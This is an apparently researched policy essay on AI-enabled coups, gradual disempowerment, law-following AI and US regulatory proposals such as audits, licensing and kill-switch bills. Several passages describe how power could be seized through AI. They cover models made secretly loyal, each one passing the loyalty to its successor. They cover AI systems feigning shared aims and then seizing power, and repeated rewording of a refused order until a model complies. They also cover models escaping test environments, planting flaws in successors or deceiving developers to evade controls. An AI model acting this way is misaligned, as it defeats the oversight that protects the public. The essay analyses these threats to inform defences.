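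Suppose a president wants the tax authority to audit 50,000 people who gave money to the opposition. At 20 hours per audit, that would take a million hours, or about 600 auditors working for a year. Managers would have to pass the order on, and some auditors would notice what their cases had in common. With AI agents, the president might need only a few technicians. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that agents could select opponents for audits without leaving any record of a conscious decision that the victims could challenge in court.

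Even rare refusals can be a check on power when an order needs many people to carry it out. If it needs 200 people and each has an independent 2% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them go along is about 1.8% (0.98 to the power of 200). If it needs only five people, the chance is about 90%.

People look at what their colleagues do when deciding whether to refuse an order, so refusals aren't independent, and a ruler can often replace whoever refuses. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead. His deputy also refused and left, and the third in line dismissed the prosecutor. The refusals helped cause an outcry that forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon resigned the following August.

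### Seizing power with fewer people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies this reasoning to the seizure of a whole state. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The report describes three mechanisms that could enable coups once AI surpasses the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design, and can control robots that replace soldiers.

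The first is open loyalty to a leader. A head of state who commands the armed forces has a legitimate reason to ask that military systems obey him. In one of the report's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority. The omission might go unnoticed until he gives an illegal order.

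The second mechanism is hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company could tell the company's AI researchers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and each generation could make its successor loyal to him too. Military robots built with those models might pass every security test and then follow his orders. Researchers have already built models that hide their goals, but according to the report, such deception was still basic and easy to discover in 2025, and detection will improve. Whether hidden loyalty becomes a serious danger depends on whether hiding it gets easier faster than detecting it.

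The third mechanism is exclusive access to new models, which AI companies use internally for months before releasing them. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a few months' lead could give a handful of executives or officials far better hacking and planning tools than anyone else has. They could use these tools even if the government had automated very little. A law requiring human involvement in the government's own decisions would therefore help least against this mechanism, though it would limit how many weapons could be hacked.

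Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high", but its scenarios are better evidence that such a coup is possible than that it is likely. All three mechanisms require AI well beyond what existed when the report came out in April 2025, and the first two also depend on armies or agencies relying on it heavily. Those institutions wouldn't have to automate everything, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening.

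The plotter also takes a risk. If his systems only pretend to share his aims, they might seize power for themselves after he has removed the people who could have stopped them.

### Losing influence without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower process, which can happen without anyone plotting to take power. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and perhaps even more because both depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, that dependence shrinks. A company that has a person check every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and governments worry that keeping human administrators will make them fall behind rival states.

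Their main example of how this affects a state is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue. Such a state depends less on its citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

Suppose a government gets €90 of every €100 of its revenue by taxing people's work and spending. A strike that halves these taxes costs it €45. If AI companies later provide €90 and people only €10, a strike that halves people's taxes costs it €5. The country may still hold elections, but the government would lose less revenue by ignoring what people want.

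Automation could also weaken other ties between a state and its people. Police officers and soldiers come from the population and can refuse to act against it, so automating their work could remove a check on the state. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret could become too complicated for people to use without AI. A state could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would solve the immediate problem of poverty. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

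The weakest part of this argument is the claim that the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that to show concentrated power would permanently disempower people, one also has to explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) likewise criticises how gradual scenarios, including this one, explain the mechanisms involved.

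Kulveit and colleagues explain how institutions that now correct each other could instead weaken together. Companies can use their wealth to influence governments, and governments can use their power to influence culture. But this doesn't show that correction would fail. Voters would still have much of their power in the early stages, when using it would do the most good. Norway also remained a democracy after finding oil. It had strong institutions beforehand and has kept taxing its citizens, so it is a hopeful example mainly for countries that act before the money arrives.

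### What a required person would add

Requiring human involvement is better suited to stopping a plotter than to stopping this slower process, because a few well-placed officers can obstruct a coup, but reviewers, however many and conscientious, can't make a government depend on its citizens' taxes again. Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among their remedies, but they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more such limits cost, the greater the incentive to get around them, and countries that impose them may fall behind those that don't.

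Most obviously, a person can refuse an order. Forethought suggests keeping junior officers in charge of small groups of autonomous weapons, so that a general can command a large force only through other people. If an army has 10,000 armed drones and each officer controls 50, a general who wants to turn them all on parliament has to persuade 200 officers. An officer who refuses withholds only 50 drones, but can also warn parliament. Alternatively, orders to a large group of weapons could require approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders.

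Rival governments may have a reason to want each other to keep people in command of their militaries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that avoiding nuclear war has depended on human control, and asks whether military AI can allow the kind of disobedience that has sometimes been needed. It suggests that each country might insist on human command in its adversaries' forces. A ruler who dislikes limits on his own army could still want them on a rival's, although he would need a way to check that the rival was complying.

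People who can't stop an abuse may still be able to report it. In the Dutch benefits affair, the tax authority's lawyer didn't get her superiors to compensate the parents, but her advice meant that they couldn't later say nobody had warned them. To report an abuse, people need enough information to recognise it. An auditor who gets 80 names with no explanation may not realise that they all come from a list of donors. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) recommends that military staff be able to see which model, data and rules shaped an output.

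People are also slow, which can protect citizens. Forethought notes that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack staff. If the law required a person to spend 20 hours on each audit, the president would again need 600 auditors. But the same rule would slow down honest audits of tax evaders, and a similar rule for benefits would delay payments to people who need them. It makes more sense to deliberately slow down only the use of coercive powers such as searches, arrests and evictions.

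### When the requirement fails

The operator may choose the reviewers. If the president finds 200 people who each have a 0.1% chance of refusing, the chance that they all comply rises from under 2% to 82%. Someone else should therefore appoint the reviewers or assign their cases, and the president shouldn't be able to dismiss them for refusing.

In a related argument about AI research, *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) says that researchers and ethics boards often know about harmful uses but have no authority to block them. It recommends legally protected vetoes over the transfer and deployment of technology. Knowing about a harmful use does achieve little without the authority to stop it, but a protected veto is also a form of power. An unelected board could use one to obstruct a lawful policy it disliked. Narrow grounds for refusal and a quick appeal to a court would reduce that danger.

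The operator may also appoint too few reviewers. If a single official signs 4,000 arrest orders in a day, the government needs to persuade only one person. A law meant to spread power needs to limit how many orders one person may approve, even if she could review them all accurately.

Even 200 independent officers can fail to stop a coup if they all get their information from the same system. In another of Forethought's scenarios, officers planning a coup hack the AI system that advises the armed forces and use it to tell everyone that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Coups often work by making resistance look hopeless, so officers who would have resisted may give up. They need a way to contact each other that doesn't go through the system.

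Finally, the ruler may abolish the requirement. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that people in authority might remove safeguards that become inconvenient. This is a serious weakness of any legal safeguard, but Forethought gives two reasons safeguards may still help. Some leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, and other powerful people may resist the removal of a rule that protects them.

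### Officials have often gone along

Human officials carried out the worst abuses in history, so relying on them for protection may seem odd. Staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme sent unlawful debt notices for years, and Dutch officials ruined families over missing signatures. Most people seem to obey bad orders, particularly those that look like routine work.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that even the most abhorrent systems still relied on people. This left people with some influence, and a system that failed to meet basic human needs would eventually collapse. Eventual collapse does little to help the victims. But a ruler who doesn't need thousands of people to cooperate is more dangerous than one who does, even if the thousands usually obey.

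Prisons are a less extreme example. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) accepts that the law restrains prison officials far less than it should, but cites research in which prisoners say that legal rules have concrete effects on their lives. A weak check can still be worth keeping if nothing better replaces it.

Needing people's cooperation doesn't always protect democracy, either. Human soldiers carried out those 200 successful coups, and officials can obstruct a lawful reform as easily as an unlawful purge. An army of machines that reliably refused to overthrow the government would be safer in this respect than many human armies have been.

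### Systems that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose building such systems, which they call "law-following AI". A law-following AI would be loyal to its operator but would refuse to break important laws, such as core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which would break the law whenever this helped its operator and the risk was worth taking. A soldier ordered to assassinate the president's rival has a legal duty to refuse and may go to prison if he obeys, but the threat of prison would not deter an AI henchman.

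They also give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner his medicine. Going without it permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. He could sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI warden did the same in a state with strong legal immunity, the prisoner would have nobody to sue, because the AI isn't a "person" under the relevant law and it deceived the staff who withheld the medicine.

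The proposal would give AI agents legal duties without the rights of a legal person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critical assessment, cites Spain's "entities without legal personality" as an existing analogue. But giving AI agents duties wouldn't compensate the prisoner, so lawmakers would also have to make the state liable.

O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical of simply banning AI agents from government, because the agents could improve public services and officials may need AI to supervise other AI. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress help enforce the proposal by funding government AI agents only if they pass a test of whether they follow the law.

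A system like this might refuse more reliably than people do, because it has no family to threaten and no career to advance. But O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods don't strongly guarantee that a system will obey the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also ask how anyone could be sure that an agent behaves as lawfully when nobody is watching, or that no secret phrase switches off its limits.

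An operator can also reword a refused order and try again. Suppose a system refuses an illegal order nine times out of ten, far more often than the official with a 2% chance of refusing. If each new wording has an independent 10% chance of success, the operator has a 90% chance of succeeding within 22 attempts. A human official who got 22 versions of the same illegal order would probably tell someone. The system would need to do the same, and Forethought recommends that AI systems alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. Using several unrelated models would also help, since 200 copies of one model may all accept the same bad argument.

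A ruler who controls parliament can legalise the persecution of his opponents, and an automated system that only follows the law would help him do it, while a human official might refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that obeying the law isn't the same as behaving morally, but think that laws are a more legitimate source of limits than an AI company's own values. Their argument supports making the law the minimum standard, but does little to justify removing everyone who might object to a bad law.

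Somebody also has to interpret the law in a crisis. If every military system deferred completely to a supreme court, the judges could take over the country. Forethought points out that human soldiers would probably ignore a court that baselessly claimed all the powers of government. For the most dangerous orders, it therefore seems sensible to require both a system that refuses illegal orders and several people who can refuse legal ones. This would be slower and more expensive than either alone, and it may not be feasible in a fast-moving battle.

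Governments may not want to buy systems that would refuse to help concentrate power. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to shape its model's behaviour, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. But *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that this document doesn't govern the models Anthropic deploys to the US Defense Department. An army can do more than almost any other customer to help someone seize power, yet it can negotiate for a model that has fewer reasons to refuse.

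## Which public controls could bind the firms and agencies that run the systems?

If an army and its supplier can agree on which orders a model will refuse, any firmer limit has to come from outside their contract. The same is true of a benefits agency and the company that sells it fraud-scoring software. A person who reviews individual cases can't set that limit, because she works for the agency and has to use the software as it is. Institutional oversight starts earlier, by controlling whether the agency may use the software at all.

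### Green's two stages

Green, who found that people can't reliably oversee algorithms in the way most policies assume, proposes a two-stage process for governments. In the first stage, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions must justify it in writing. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, is poorly suited to the decision or can't be trusted, the agency shouldn't use it, even with a person checking every result. If the agency plans to rely on human review, it needs evidence that the review works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and must wait for public review and approval before using the algorithm.

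Suppose an agency pays benefits to 100,000 families and can investigate 2,000 of them for fraud each year. Its investigators choose the files themselves and find fraud in 240. A company offers a score that it says would raise that number to 400.

Under Green's proposal, the agency couldn't just repeat the company's figure. It could run a trial in which investigators choose 1,000 files using the score and 1,000 without it. If they find 200 frauds with the score and 120 without, the difference is eight percentage points, give or take about three, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The agency needs to know how well the investigators and the software perform together, and the trial measures this.

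The agency would also have to look at the 800 innocent families that the score helped to select. If 480 of them are single parents, who make up only a fifth of claimants, the score finds more fraud by putting most of the burden on one group. The harm depends on what an investigation involves. A letter asking for a payslip is a nuisance, but an innocent family could lose its home if the agency stops payments while it investigates.

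These questions would then go to the public. In the Dutch benefits affair, Green's process would have required the tax authority to defend its use of nationality as a risk factor before it switched the model on in 2013. But the process controls only the algorithm, not the law behind it, so the rule that made parents repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake could have survived.

Public approval also gives weak protection to an unpopular minority. Most voters don't claim the benefit, and many would approve a score meant to catch fraud. The rights test in the first stage must therefore apply regardless of public opinion. Approval should also lapse when the agency substantially changes the model, because the public approved only the earlier version.

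A more serious problem is that the agency's existing methods never had to pass such a test. In the earlier housing benefit example, the software made 600 fewer wrong decisions a year than the caseworkers, so a two-year approval process would have led to 1,200 more wrong decisions. The agency could shorten the wait by running its trial early, and it should judge its current methods by the same measures. Green's burden of proof makes good sense for a tool that can cut off someone's income, but much less for one that sends appointment reminders.

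### Assessments, audits and incident reports

Green's first stage is a demanding impact assessment. Canada's federal agencies already complete a simpler one, a questionnaire that sorts each automated system into one of four impact levels, with stricter duties at the higher levels. The agency answers the questions itself, partly using information from its supplier. An agency that has promised ministers a new system has a reason to choose answers that give it a lower impact level.

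Independent auditors need access to the system and its results. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a person's judgment, and each employer decides whether its tool does. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by pointing to a recruiter who has the final say.

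Auditors also tend to please whoever pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and spot-checked their work. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The risks of an AI model are harder to measure than pollution, but the conflict of interest is the same, and a regulator could copy the remedy fairly cheaply.

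Incident reporting depends on the firm noticing that something went wrong and telling a regulator. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it.

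That 15-day deadline wouldn't have helped the Philadelphia police much, since Anthropic told them about Claude's false murder tip nine days after discovering it. The law probably wouldn't have covered the tip either, because the state definitions mostly require actual harm such as death or injury. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft from June 2026 dropped the harm requirement, so it would also cover near misses. But unlike the state laws, the draft doesn't cover models that use deception to evade their developer's controls.

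CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should publish and implement safety frameworks. This is a useful start because outsiders can compare what a firm promised with what it did, but the firm decides what to promise. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is less than a millionth of Anthropic's $1.3 trillion valuation when it went public in November.

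### Permission, inspection and the power to halt

A regulator has far more leverage if a developer needs its approval before releasing a model, but it still has to be able to test the model. In its comments on a blueprint for regulating frontier AI, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that such an approval requirement binds only in proportion to the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body.

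Suppose five developers each submit four models a year, and one team of testers needs six weeks per model. The team can test about eight of the 20, so the law must specify what happens to the other 12. If approval is automatic after a deadline, an overworked regulator lets untested models through. If there is no deadline, the staff shortage blocks models that no legislator voted to ban. Two more teams would be enough to test all 20, and hiring them would be cheap for an industry of this size.

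The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee also wants a federal role in testing.

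Evaluators who work inside a company see models earlier and can ask the engineers questions. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) calls independent monitors one of the most promising suggestions and wants to require them at every company. Such monitoring can fail, as it did at JPMorgan, which lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on trades made in London even though its regulator had about 65 examiners stationed at the bank. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had withheld information and that the examiners had missed warning signs. On-site monitors evidently also need a right to see everything and the expertise to know what matters.

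The power to halt a system is a fallback for when these earlier checks fail. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

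A halt order works only on copies that the developer controls, so it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The order also gets harder to use as more people depend on the model. If a thousand hospitals use the model to read scans, an official will hesitate to shut it down on uncertain evidence. Throttling is a useful middle course because the developer could keep serving the hospitals while cutting off new customers and autonomous agents.

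### Liability, competition law and public computing

Liability can bind firms without a regulator, because an injured person can sue, the court can make the firm hand over evidence, and the prospect of paying damages gives the firm a reason to be careful. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, is what would create consequences for developers who breach their other duties. It also calls liability the hardest part to define, because the blueprint states it only as a principle.

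Liability works badly when the damage is very small or very large. The false murder tip did almost no measurable damage, so a lawsuit over it would have been worth very little, even though the same fault could matter a great deal next time. If a model instead caused $5 trillion of damage, Anthropic could pay only about a quarter of it, even if it could sell itself for the full $1.3 trillion, which seems unlikely after such an accident. The company therefore has too little financial reason to prevent the worst accidents, so rules that apply beforehand are needed.

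Competition law can limit a firm's power over its customers. Authorities can block a merger, and courts can order a dominant firm to change its conduct or sell part of its business. A benefits agency that can choose among six suppliers is much harder for a supplier to pressure than an agency that has only one. But cases can take years. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and got a decision on remedies only in September 2025. More competition may also reduce safety, because a firm with five close rivals has more reason to cut its testing short. If the firms agreed to slow down together, they might be breaking competition law.

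A government could instead build its own computing capacity. University researchers could then test models without a developer's permission, and an agency could run a downloadable model on public machines, so that no supplier could switch it off. But Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest about $2 billion a day in 2026, so a $1 billion public centre would equal half a day of their investment. That may be plenty to check claims about a fraud score's fairness, but it is far too little to keep up with frontier models. The centre also would not give the public access to models that developers keep private.

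### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in the newsletter Transformer, reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

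| | FRONTIER Act, as revised in November | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule for release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | An advanced model needs approval first | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |

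The FRONTIER Act changed a good deal within six months. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, the June draft that dropped the requirement of actual harm. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), that draft would have required large developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, with penalties and court orders for those who didn't. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it would override so many state laws.

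The July version was narrower. It would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures but mostly left states in charge of how people use AI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The November revision sets a federal minimum that states can exceed.

The MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. That approach is informal, so a president can drop it at any time. The main risk of licensing is a bottleneck in testing, although private testers might expand faster than a government office.

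Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, which seems right on the points they compare. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under the act, CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, limit the inputs used to develop them, and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". CAISI could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research. But a developer could meet the oversight requirement with signatures alone unless CAISI also specified how much time reviewers get for each code change and how often they must catch planted errors.

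### Models that stay inside the company

A rule that applies at release doesn't cover a model the developer uses only internally. Such a model can still do harm, for instance by breaking out of a test environment or putting a hidden flaw into its successor. It may also give the developer's executives capabilities that nobody else has. If release requires approval and internal use doesn't, a developer has a reason to keep its best models to itself for longer.

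The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models before internal deployment as well as before release. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups asked the Senate for much the same, along with binding government standards. Defining when internal deployment begins is the hard part, because engineers have to run a model to train and test it. A workable trigger might be when the model gets access to the company's own code or the internet, because it can then start to affect things outside the test.

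California already requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their systems. The state has little means of checking the developers' conclusions.

The evaluator METR got much further with Anthropic, which gave it access to internal data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which is a good reason not to rely on developers' summaries.

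Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers speed up too. That reason is plausible, but a company with something to hide could give the same one. Readers can't tell whether the redactions were justified, so they have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see. This is better than trusting Anthropic alone, but METR saw the evidence only because Anthropic allowed it to.

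An AI regulator could read the unredacted assessment without publishing it, much as European regulators and courts can already do with the trade secrets behind a credit score. Five days after METR's report, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had reached the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own policy, based on what it expected from future models. A company that sells shares can face lawsuits if it leaves out something important, but the public has no comparable right to learn about a dangerous model.

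### Capture and delay

Critics of regulation often warn that the largest firms will end up writing the rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes a recent example, a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. He considers the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is now. A firm that calls for regulation may therefore want a mild law that forestalls a stricter one.

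The risk of regulatory capture should affect which rules legislators adopt, but it doesn't justify having none. Without any federal law, the firms write their own rules, which is the most complete form of capture. Legislators can make it harder for firms to gain influence by having the regulator choose the auditors, barring evaluators from taking jobs at the firms they inspected, and leaving states free to go further. A firm that wins over the federal regulator would then still have to deal with states such as California and New York.

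Delay worries supporters of regulation more than its opponents. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, they would apply from September 2028. At the doubled pace METR estimated, Anthropic's models would improve as much on well-specified tasks in those 18 months as they would in three years at the earlier pace. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that some people expect AI to be able to train a more powerful successor on its own as early as next summer.

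The most urgent power would come first, since the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately. The White House's AI task force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Legislators can work quickly if they want to. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, notes that the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks. However, introducing a bill is much easier than passing one. Congress could shorten the wait by starting with duties that need few new staff, such as notifying the regulator when a powerful model goes into internal use.

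### Competitors and state power

CSIS reports that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI out of concern that it would hold back development. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of their foreign rivals and testing a model before release takes six weeks. If the developers stopped work during testing, they would lose almost a quarter of their lead. In practice they would keep working on the next model, so release rules should shorten their lead by much less.

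The objection is stronger against limits on how fast capabilities may grow, because those slow the research itself. A country that adopts them alone loses real ground in the race, and whether that is sensible depends on how likely one thinks a disaster is. CAISI could make the limits conditional on rivals doing the same, if it could verify that they were.

The last objection is that these controls would give the government too much power over the firms. If the administration had been able to withhold a licence or halt a model during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, it would have had a quicker way to punish the company. All three bills place the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at will. A president could therefore use the controls against a critic's firm and spare a friend's, even if the friend's model were more dangerous.

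Supporters answer that the law can limit how officials use the power. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, promises "strong government oversight and due process" and confines emergency orders to serious and immediate dangers. To make these limits effective, Congress could require written evidence for each order and have orders expire after, say, 14 days unless a judge extends them. Moving the power to an independent commission would give the president less control over the regulator.

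Judges are an imperfect safeguard. They issued opposite rulings in Anthropic's two cases, and they can't force an official to act against a firm he wants to protect. Only state laws would help in that situation, which is a good reason for Congress to leave them in place.
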